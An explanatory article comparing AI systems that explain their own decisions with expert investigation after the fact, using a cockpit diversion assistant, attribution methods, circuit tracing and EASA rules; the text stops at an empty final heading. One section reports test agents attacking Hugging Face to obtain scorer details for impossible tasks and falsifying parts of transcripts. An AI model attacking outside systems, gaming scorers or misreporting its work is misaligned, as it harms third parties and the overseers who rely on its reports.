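# AI systems that explain their own decisions during use, and how this differs from expert explanation after the fact

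## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

A self-explaining AI system explains its own outputs as part of its operation, so the person relying on an output can ask the system for the reason. The usual alternative is for specialists to reconstruct the reason afterwards from records and internal measurements. Self-explanation is older than today's neural networks. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a rule-based medical program of the 1970s that could answer simple English questions about its advice.

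Suppose an airliner's destination has just closed, and a cockpit assistant built on a neural network recommends diverting to South airport. North airport is nearer, so the pilot asks, "Why not North?" She has a few minutes before she must commit. She needs an explanation during use, one that reaches her while it can still affect what she does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this operational explainability and treats it separately from what developers and investigators need. Months later, an investigator asks about the same recommendation, with engineers to help and recordings to replay. The investigator can wait for an after-the-fact expert explanation, in which a specialist reconstructs why the system behaved as it did.

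### What "post-hoc" runs together

Writers on explainable AI often call an explanation "post-hoc", Latin for "after this". The term conflates when the explanation arrives (during use or afterwards), who produces it (the system or an expert) and how they produce it (as part of computing the decision or in a further step). These do not have to go together, though they seem to in the cockpit, where the machine gives the pilot a quick answer and an engineer gives the investigator a slow one.

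Suppose the assistant is a language model and the pilot types "why?" one second after the recommendation appears. The model itself answers in time for the pilot to use the explanation. But the recommendation was already complete, and the model writes its explanation in a new round of computation, which may or may not draw on whatever produced "South". The explanation is therefore post-hoc even though it arrives during use.

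Or suppose the assistant is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the crosswind at North above the limit?", and that it records each branch it takes. Those branches are the computation, so no further step is needed to produce an explanation, even if an investigator first reads the record months after the flight. An expert can also explain a decision during the flight. An engineer on the ground could watch the assistant's internal readings on a screen and radio the pilot an account of why it recommends South.

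Published definitions differ on what makes an explanation post-hoc. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) call a method self-explaining if it generates the explanation together with the prediction, using information the model emits while predicting, and post-hoc if it performs an additional operation afterwards. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) define post-hoc methods as those that explain a model after training, where the model was built without regard for explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) uses the term for explanations that may tell us something useful without showing how the model works. He includes the reasons people give for their own actions, and he adds that the division is not absolute.

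Researchers also classify individual systems inconsistently. Danilevsky and colleagues list a 2019 text-generating system by Rajani and colleagues as self-explaining, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite 2019 work by the same team as an example of post-hoc text generation.

A post-hoc explanation is one that a further step produces after the output exists, whether a millisecond or a month later. For someone deciding whether to believe the explanation, that step matters more than the length of the delay, because it can produce an explanation that fails to match how the decision was made. "Self-explaining system" is best defined more broadly than in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey, to cover any system that produces its own explanations, including a language model that explains its output a second later.

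### The pilot's question

A neural network takes in weather reports, fuel state and runway data as numbers and transforms them arithmetically, layer by layer, into a recommendation. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. An engineer can record all of them, but they aren't labelled with the human concepts the pilot reasons with, such as "crosswind above the limit", so showing them to her would explain nothing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, similarly argues that showing someone a chain of causes does not amount to explaining it, and that for most AI models a lay user could not interpret the chain anyway.

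On Miller's reading of that research, people instead want an answer to a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, something else they had expected. They seldom ask only why P happened. The pilot stated her foil. If she had asked only "Why South?", her foil could have been North, circling until the destination reopened, or turning back, and each of these calls for a different answer. The answer also has to distinguish the fact from the foil, so "South has a long enough runway" doesn't help if North has one too.

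A stated foil makes the explainer's job easier. Miller takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton: to answer a contrastive question, one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the fact. Miller's example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", although eyes and wings are also part of what makes something a beetle. Similarly, "the crosswind at North is above the limit" can settle the pilot's question without mentioning fuel or terrain. Her foil also shows that she expected distance to decide the matter, which is where her understanding of the situation differs from the assistant's. If she had not stated a foil, reading her question as "why South rather than not South?" would not have helped, since Lipton showed that this amounts to a request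 for all the causes.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, as Miller reports, disagree that every "why" question implies a foil. They hold that some questions are about a plain fact and need an uninterrupted causal chain in reply, and that people ask contrastive questions mostly when something unexpected has happened. The cockpit example fits their view rather well, since the investigator may want the whole chain from sensor to screen, while the pilot wants to know one difference. An expert's report could therefore be complete and correct but still be the wrong thing to show the pilot.

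Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which describe how a minimal change to the input would have led to another output. "If the wind at North dropped by ten knots, the assistant would recommend North" is counterfactual. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes the two, but notes that the difference blurs when a system chooses between only two options. With a dozen airports in range, the difference matters again, because the smallest change that stops the assistant from recommending South might make it recommend an airport the pilot never asked about.

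### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the assistant correctly answers that the crosswind at North is above the limit. The pilot confirms this in the weather report and accepts South. But the network may have reached "South" in another way. Perhaps North rarely appeared among the diversions in its training data, so the network gave it a low score regardless of the wind.

The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The failure is hard to see because the crosswind answer is a good argument for the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu in which faithfulness concerns the model's decision-making process, not whether the explanation is a sound argument for the right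 answer. Miller calls such an argument a "justification", which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system made it. The justification does no harm on this flight, but the wind at North may be calm on the next one, and a pilot who believes the assistant accounts for wind will trust a recommendation that does not.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider an extra component that learns from examples of human explanations to write explanations of a model's decisions. This training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and in a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Miller notes that when designers want to win a user's trust, a less likely but more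 convincing explanation can seem like the better one to give.

Meske and colleagues give two explanations for an imagined hospital system's recommendation of a lower dose of medication. One is a list of scores for the inputs: age +0.12, recent blood pressure readings −0.08, kidney tests +0.15. The other is a fluent statement that the patient's readings have been good for a month and that her kidneys need gentler treatment. Most nurses would surely prefer the statement, even though it leaves out age, which has the second-largest score. If positive scores favour the lower dose, the statement also cites the blood pressure readings in support of a recommendation they counted against. Meske and colleagues say openly that the systems they propose put communication ahead of technical transparency. These systems answer "Why does this make sense?" and leave "How did the AI decide?" to other tools.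 A pilot who asks "Why not North?" probably believes the answer covers both questions.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in explanations that language models wrote for two sets of test questions. The paper cautions that its sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility instead of human readers. Even with a solid correlation, the pilot could not tell from the fluency of a single explanation whether it was faithful.

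### Elton's proposal

*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) sets out what a trustworthy self-explaining system would need. Elton, who worked on medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, started from how people trust one another. Brains are about as opaque as neural networks, but he argued that we still trust each other's explanations when we believe that the speaker is not deceiving us and that the words match the process behind the decision.

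Elton's system outputs a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each. In the cockpit, these might be 95 per cent for "South" and 60 per cent for "because of the crosswind at North", so the pilot would know to trust the recommendation more than the reason. Engineers can estimate these figures without much computation by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. Elton also adds a warning light for inputs outside the range of the training data. His simplest method is to alert the user when a new input falls outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For example, the light should come on if volcanic ash had closed the destination and no training flight had encountered ash.

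The explanation still needs a tie to the decision, or it is just a second prediction. Elton's example is a pair of networks that classify nodules in lung scans. Each has one branch for how likely the nodule is to be cancerous and another for visual attributes that doctors use, such as how round or spiky it is. The designers presented the attributes as the explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objected that they had given no evidence that the two outputs were related at all. (Networks with a concept layer meet this objection by computing the decision from the named attributes.) He proposed a score for each attribute *A*ⱼ, computed at the layer where the branches split:

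*R*(*A*ⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(*L*ᵢ, *D*) × MI(*L*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ)

Here *D* is the diagnosis, *L*ᵢ is one activation in the shared layer, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The score is high when the same activations are informative about both the attribute and the diagnosis. But it can be high even if the diagnosis branch makes no use of the attribute. Doctors use these attributes because they are associated with cancer, so an activation that carries information about an attribute will tend to carry information about cancer too. As a second check, Elton suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If it does worse than the original network, the original must be using something that the explanation leaves out.

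Elton only sketches this approach and reports no experiment with a complete system. He also leaves open whether his methods would work on far more advanced AI that had an incentive to deceive.

### Do simple approximations mislead?

Elton wanted self-explanation because he distrusted the common shortcut of fitting a few readable rules to a network's behaviour. His argument starts from double descent, the finding that as a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as theory predicts, then falls again past a certain size. Elton takes this as a sign that large networks work by smooth interpolation between a huge number of training examples. Such a network, trained on noisy points along a parabola, would fit them well without extracting the rule that *y* grows with the square of *x*. A readable rule might describe the network's outputs over the range of the data, but the network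 would not be using that rule, and anyone who relied on it outside that range would go wrong.

Elton also points to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many models can be equally accurate on the same data but work differently internally. In one study of Alzheimer's disease that Elton cites, researchers trained a network on the same brain scans more than once, changing only the random starting values. Visualisations of what the network relied on differed from run to run.

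The Rashomon point has held up best. Danilevsky and colleagues likewise warn that a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates a complex one, may reach its predictions by a completely different mechanism. Miller is less concerned about this, and thinks an AI system should have a separate, more abstract model of its own decision-making only for explanation, even if that model is only approximate. Elton also grants that every explanation approximates, but he wants explanations to approximate the steps the network takes, whereas a surrogate only has to reproduce its outputs.

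The claim that networks only interpolate is much more doubtful. Double descent concerns error rates, and a network that fits every training point can still compute something general between them. Researchers have since found parts of language models that look much like rules. Meske and colleagues cite work that reverse-engineered how GPT-2 determines whether one number is greater than another. They also cite work that found "successor heads", components that step to the next item in an ordered series and appear across different model designs. These few mechanisms undercut the idea that networks contain no rules, though they do not show that a diversion recommendation would reduce to a few rules.

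Elton's other disputed premise is that opaque networks will remain in use. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly. Elton concedes that no rigorous analysis supports the trade-off, but points out that the best systems in fields such as computer vision are all deep networks. Madsen and colleagues suspect this is partly habit, since companies pick ready-made general models and think about explanation later. They also criticise models built for interpretability, which often constrain only one part of the network and leave the rest opaque. The cockpit assistant uses wind, fuel and runway length, a short list of quantities that pilots already understand. This favours Rudin's view, but an assistant that also had to process radar images or free-text notices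 would be closer to the cases Elton had in mind.

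## Explaining a decision after the fact, with experts and records

Investigators who want to know why the assistant recommended South can run it again as often as they like and with different inputs, which the pilot could not do. They first retrieve the record of the flight and replay it. They then measure which inputs or internal parts of the network mattered, test the result by changing those parts, and write an account.

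### From the record to the account

Investigators can retrieve only what the manufacturer chose to record before the flight. They need the inputs exactly as the network received them, errors included, along with the output and the software version. An archived weather report is a poor substitute because the assistant may have had an older one. The airline or the manufacturer usually holds the data, so outsiders need legal powers or permission to see it. Getting access can take longer than all the computing that follows.

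To replay the decision, engineers load the same version of the network, feed it the recorded inputs and check that it outputs "South" again. This takes seconds, provided the manufacturer kept a copy of that version. A language model is harder to replay because it normally picks its words partly at random. Engineers also need the random numbers it used on the flight. Without them, they can run the model many times and report how often it recommends South. A successful replay gives engineers every activation, even if nobody recorded any during the flight.

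Engineers then take measurements from the network. Some methods only vary its inputs, so engineers just need permission to run it. Others trace the activations, which requires a copy of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes local explanations of how a model reached a single prediction from global explanations of how it reaches predictions in general. An accident investigator mostly wants a local explanation, while a certifier also needs a global one.

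Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible. Suppose the measurements suggest that the network recommended South because of the crosswind at North. Engineers set the recorded crosswind to zero, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. If it still recommends South, the crosswind was not necessary for the recommendation, and the engineers look for another reason. Perhaps the network gives North a low score because North rarely appeared in its training data. They can test this easily by swapping the two airports' names in the input while leaving the wind, runway and distance figures where they were. If the network still recommends the airport named South, the weather did not decide the recommendation.

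These tests are poor evidence when an altered input combines values that never occur together, such as a severe storm and no wind, because the network may behave differently on impossible weather than it did on the flight. Choosing realistic changes takes someone who understands both aviation and the network. Writing the account takes the same expertise, since it has to state which tests the engineers ran and which explanations they could not exclude. People do most of the work in these last two steps, which can take weeks.

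### Dividing the credit among inputs

The usual sealed-box methods are attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the output. Suppose two factors, the weather and the runway, raise the assistant's score for South. The score is 0 with neither factor, 6 with the weather alone, 2 with the runway alone, and 12 with both. Together the factors add 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a long runway matters more on a wet day.

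Four of the 12 points appear only when weather and the runway are both present, so the engineers can't divide the score correctly by changing one factor at a time. If they remove weather, the score falls from 12 to 2, and if they remove the runway instead, it falls to 6. This method gives weather 10 points and the runway 6, a total of 16, because it counts the shared 4 twice. If they start from nothing and add one factor at a time, weather gets 6 and the runway gets 2, a total of 8, because this method leaves out the shared 4.

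Shapley attribution divides the points so that they add up. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players who achieve more together than apart. It averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could arrive. Weather adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 8. The runway adds 2 or 6, so it gets 4. The general formula for factor *i* among *n* factors is

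φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over every set of factors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and *v* is the score with only those factors present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* arrive before *i*. Two factors require four runs of the network, but twenty require over a million, so practical versions such as SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimate the average from a sample.

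LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It generates many altered versions of the input and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few input features, to the network's outputs, counting versions that resemble the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The simple model is the surrogate that Elton distrusted, although in LIME it is meant to approximate the network only for inputs similar to the original.

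LIME's result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. The South example has only four versions to fit. If the engineers weight them equally, LIME gives weather 8 and runway 4, the same as Shapley. If they halve the weight for each missing factor, it gives about 8.7 and 4.7. As they reduce the weight of distant versions further, the result approaches 10 and 6, the same as removing one factor at a time.

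| Method | Weather | Runway | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one factor to neither | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing factor | 8.7 | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| Removing one factor from both | 10 | 6 | 16 |

All four methods agree that weather matters more, but with more factors they can disagree even about the ranking. Suppose the assistant receives the wind twice, in a forecast and in a report from the tower. Either source alone raises the score by 6, both together also raise it by 6, and the runway adds 2. Removing either wind source changes nothing, because the other is still there. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives both wind sources 0 and ranks the runway first, while Shapley gives them 3 each and ranks the runway last. The crosswind test can miss a factor in the same way, because a reason can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary to it.

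Engineers also have to decide what "without weather" means. The network needs a number for the wind, so they must supply one, such as zero, the seasonal average, or the value from another flight. Their choice can change the score with neither factor and the score with runway alone, which in turn changes how much credit each method gives the weather. Engineers must also choose what to explain. To answer "Why not North?", they would attribute the difference between the two airports' scores rather than South's score alone.

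In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four real datasets. For each pair of methods, they checked, among other things, how many top-ranked inputs the two shared and whether they ranked them in the same order. The methods often disagreed. Most of the data scientists the researchers interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work, and many resolved them by rules of thumb, such as going with a favourite method.

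Some researchers take this as a reason to give up on post-hoc explanation. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, cite systematic disagreement between explanation methods on identical cases and call for neural networks that people can interpret by design. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, go further and would keep machine learning out of any function that needs explaining, because post-hoc rationales need not be faithful.

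In the South example, the figures 10, 8 and 6 for weather are all correct, but they measure different things. The score would drop by 10 without the weather, the weather contributes 8 on average, and it achieves 6 alone. An investigator can report all three figures and explain each one, so I think the disagreement does less harm in an investigation than when a user sees a single figure and has no time to find out how the engineers computed it.

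### Tracing the computation inside

An input attribution shows that the weather mattered but not what the network did with it. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to try to show the intermediate steps in a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

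A single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated functions, so researchers cannot simply tell what each neuron stands for by examining it. Instead, they train a replacement for part of the network, built from units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the results as a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. The graph also includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

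The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the points and losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for. This often leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher labels the features by reading passages that activate them, then groups features with related meanings.

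In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. The researchers then tested the path through Texas in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for "say a capital" largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

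That last experiment is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the replacement model, which, like any surrogate, may work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them with experiments on the original model. If a cockpit assistant ran on a language model, an investigator could likewise look for a feature that represents a crosswind above the limit, then suppress it to see whether "South" changes to "North".

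The investigator would probably not get that far. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the examples they published are successes they selected. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for a small research model picked the same next word as the original 50 per cent of the time, on a test that left out words the original predicted with very high confidence. Anthropic estimated at the time that it took a person a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. A cockpit assistant's prompt, with weather reports and airport notices, could run to thousands of words. Training the replacement also takes substantial resources, though engineers do it only once per model.

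The original method also ignored part of the computation. Its graphs showed what information the model's attention layers moved from one word position to another, but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) filled part of this gap by explaining attention in terms of features and adding the result to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traces attention, but it needs only a single run of the original model, with no replacement model to train.

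Access has also improved. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind. Outsiders can therefore check the method on public models, but they would still need the manufacturer's weights to apply it to a proprietary cockpit assistant. Graphs that are easier to produce can also take just as long to understand.

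### What regulators ask for

In aviation, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, sets separate objectives for explanations that serve engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EASA groups these under "development and post-ops" explainability. The guidance is preliminary and not yet binding, but manufacturers can use it to see what the agency expects to require.

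Under objective EXP-01, the applicant (usually the manufacturer) lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, it describes what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that there are no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods to meet these needs. EASA mentions local approximation as one candidate, among others that suit image-recognition networks, but describes its list as illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge. A manufacturer could therefore document either LIME or Shapley and satisfy the wording of EXP-03, although the two can rank the same inputs differently.

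EASA is much more specific about recording. Other objectives require the system to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and EXP-08 adds the results to the recorded data. If the assistant had been outside the conditions it was designed for when it recommended South, investigators would find that in the record. EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the operation, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system starts, and continue for as long as the system operates.

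Accident investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs and to tell when communication between the system and the user broke down. Identifying a breakdown may require voice recordings or images of what the user did. If the system is airborne, EASA expects a crashworthy memory on board that keeps its data for long periods without power, and a way to find it after an accident. The manufacturer also has to supply tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse. Recordings used for airlines' routine monitoring and manufacturers' continuing safety assessments don't need crash protection.

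These provisions do not mention activations. The omission hardly matters if the network always gives the same output for the same input, because engineers can recompute the activations from the recorded inputs and an archived copy of the network. If an assistant uses random numbers, the manufacturer would have to record those too, and would have to read EXP-09's phrase "necessary to explain" broadly enough to include them.

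European law also gives some people outside the industry a right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. A pilot could use it if an airline rejected her job application on the basis of such a system's output, but not to find out why a cockpit assistant preferred South.

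The date from which people can use this right is not entirely clear. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (the date for Annex III) and 2 August 2028. Since Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 86 also does not specify how to check that an explanation is faithful.

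### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A recent investigation shows how much experts can learn about a decision from plentiful records when they cannot replay it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

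The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works. This was too much to read in six days, so the investigators had other AI agents read most of it, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

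The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to mainly want information about how the automated scorer worked, and were less interested in the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. An AI agent classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The main motive appeared to be scorer information for about 60 and solutions or past attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

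The evidence for the agents' motives was what they wrote, which may not match what produced their behaviour. A replay could have tested this, for example by giving agents the scorer's code at the start and seeing whether they still attacked. But the investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope did not include how training had given rise to the behaviour. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The AI model that read the transcripts was one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

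The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. Even so, within weeks they corrected the first public account of the motive, which OpenAI's agents could hardly have done by explaining their own actions.

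### What an investigation can do for the pilot

Extra time is useful mainly because it allows more tests. LIME could explain a small network's output in seconds, perhaps while the pilot was still deciding, and EASA notes that the methods engineers document under EXP-03 may also support explanations for end users. But the pilot could not swap the airports' names and run the assistant again, or compare three attribution methods that disagreed, as investigators can. Investigators can also bring in people who had no part in building the assistant, whereas the pilot can learn the assistant's reasons only from the assistant itself.

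An investigation can still help later crews. If it found that the assistant scored North low regardless of the wind, the manufacturer could retrain the network, and the airline could warn its pilots in the meantime. But the pilot who asked "Why not North?" needed an answer before she committed to South. EASA addresses that need in separate objectives, which cover what the system itself tells the user.

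## What a cockpit assistant has to explain, and when

EASA asks for "understandable" information on how an AI system came to its results, for people who use the system in their work. EASA applies the word "operational" to any activity the system supports, so these people may be pilots, air traffic controllers or maintenance engineers. Explainability is too vague to certify as it stands, so EASA breaks it into five attributes. An explanation should be understandable, relevant, timely and valid, and have a suitable level of abstraction, which EASA uses to mean the amount of detail.

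Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover these attributes and the warnings a system should give about its limits. For six of the objectives, EASA also describes an "anticipated means of compliance", its provisional view of how a manufacturer could meet the objective.

EASA expects that as AI systems take on more authority, users will know less about the logic behind the systems' actions, which may reduce their trust in the systems or make them work with the systems less effectively. It does not claim that explanations always raise trust. Trust also depends on the user's past experience with the system, and an explanation that warns of a malfunction is unlikely to increase it.

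### How the need grows with the system's authority

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share authority with the user, and the need for explanation depends heavily on the level.

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
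| 1B | Helps the user decide | Assistant that offers the best diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | Does its share of a fixed division of tasks | Automatic configuration for the approach | What it has decided and done |
| 2B | Works with the user on a shared goal | Virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot aircraft | Enough to negotiate over a plan |
| 3A | Acts alone unless the user overrides it | Drones that one person manages from the ground | Enough to decide whether to override |
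| 3B | Acts with no user at all | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing during operation |

At Level 1A, EASA thinks the existing rules for flight decks are enough. For large aeroplanes, these rules require a design that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still happen. The South assistant is at Level 1B and is nearly identical to EASA's example. The pilot makes the decision, so she needs an explanation that helps her make it.

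At Level 2B, if the tower had just told her that the crosswind at North had dropped to 26 knots, she could also give the assistant this figure and propose North instead. EASA expects a Level 2B system to evaluate solutions that the user proposes and to revise its assessment of the situation when the user asks. The assistant would have to reassess North with the new figure, then either change its recommendation or explain why South is still better.

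This kind of exchange is much more likely to expose an unfaithful explanation. If North's low score came from the training data, the new wind figure would not change the recommendation, and the assistant would have to give another reason for it. A pilot who refuted two or three reasons would start to suspect that none was the real one. At Level 1B, where she hears one reason and then decides, she might never find out that this reason had not produced the recommendation.

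### What an explanation can contain

Under EXP-10, the manufacturer works out what explanation is needed for each output relevant to the user's tasks. A list of runway lengths probably needs no explanation, while a recommendation to divert needs one. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous, so that the user perceives it correctly, understands it in the context of the task and can act on it. The explanation "crosswind above limit" could fail this requirement because an airline may set a lower limit than the aircraft's manufacturer, and the pilot may need to know which limit the explanation refers to.

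EXP-12 deals with relevance. An explanation is relevant if the user can use it to assess whether the system's decision is appropriate, so a reason that merely makes the pilot comfortable with South does not qualify. EASA suggests six kinds of content, all of them optional. For the South recommendation, they could be:

- the goal, which is to land as soon as possible within the aircraft's limits
- the assumptions and context of the system's training, including how few diversions to North were in the data
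- the system's usual way of reasoning, either as causes and effects or as steps and weights
- the elements of the situation that it took into account, such as a wet runway
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data, such as a forecast or a report from the tower.

EASA compares the last of these to a crew where one pilot needs to know where the other got the weather. The assistant may have a tower report of 36 knots while the pilot is looking at a forecast of 27. They would seem to disagree about whether North is safe, when they are actually using different numbers. The assistant can clear this up in a few seconds by naming its source.

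The trade-offs are more awkward for the airline that buys the system. It may have had the assistant adjusted to favour South because it has engineers there. A pilot who knows this can discount that preference when she is worried about fuel. If the assistant mentions only the crosswind, she will think the recommendation is based only on safety, when it is partly commercial.

EASA's list has no entry for the option the system rejected, so a manufacturer could supply all six kinds of content about South without answering "Why not North?" The pilot can still ask for more, since EXP-16 requires the system to give an explanation or further details on request.

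In EXP-13, EASA wants the amount of detail in an explanation to depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system. A novice may need the reasoning spelled out, while an experienced captain may not. A long explanation takes effort to absorb and can slow a pilot down at a critical moment, but one that is too short may not help her understand what the system is doing. EXP-14 says that users should be able to change the level of detail where the system allows customisation. The designer can also set a default level, or have the system adapt it to circumstances within limits fixed in advance.

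Basing an explanation's level of detail on the user's trust is questionable. EASA reasons that users might accept fewer details if they trust the system and ask for more if they don't. This probably does describe what people want. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the most likely to follow a bad recommendation, and this approach would also give her the least information to catch it.

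### Validity has no test

Under EXP-17, the manufacturer should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. EASA gives no means of compliance and does not define "valid" in the objective. Three other objectives also lack a means of compliance, but they concern things an assessor can inspect fairly easily, such as training material. Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which EASA suggests no method.

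"Valid" could mean that the explanation is a sound justification for the decision, or that it is faithful. A manufacturer that only had to supply a justification could meet EXP-17 by checking the assistant's statements against weather reports, without examining the network. Checking the other attributes would not reveal the problem either, because an unfaithful explanation can still be clear, brief and on time, and the pilot can only judge its relevance if she assumes it is faithful.

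Manufacturers could borrow a test from accident investigators. They could run the assistant on several thousand simulated diversions, change the factor each explanation cites, and count how often the recommendation changes as the explanation implies. They would only need to do this before certification and after each update. They would have to allow for cases where the cited factor was enough to produce the recommendation, but changing it makes no difference because another factor was also enough. EASA would also have to set an acceptable success rate, which it has not had to do while the objective has no test.

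### When the explanation should arrive

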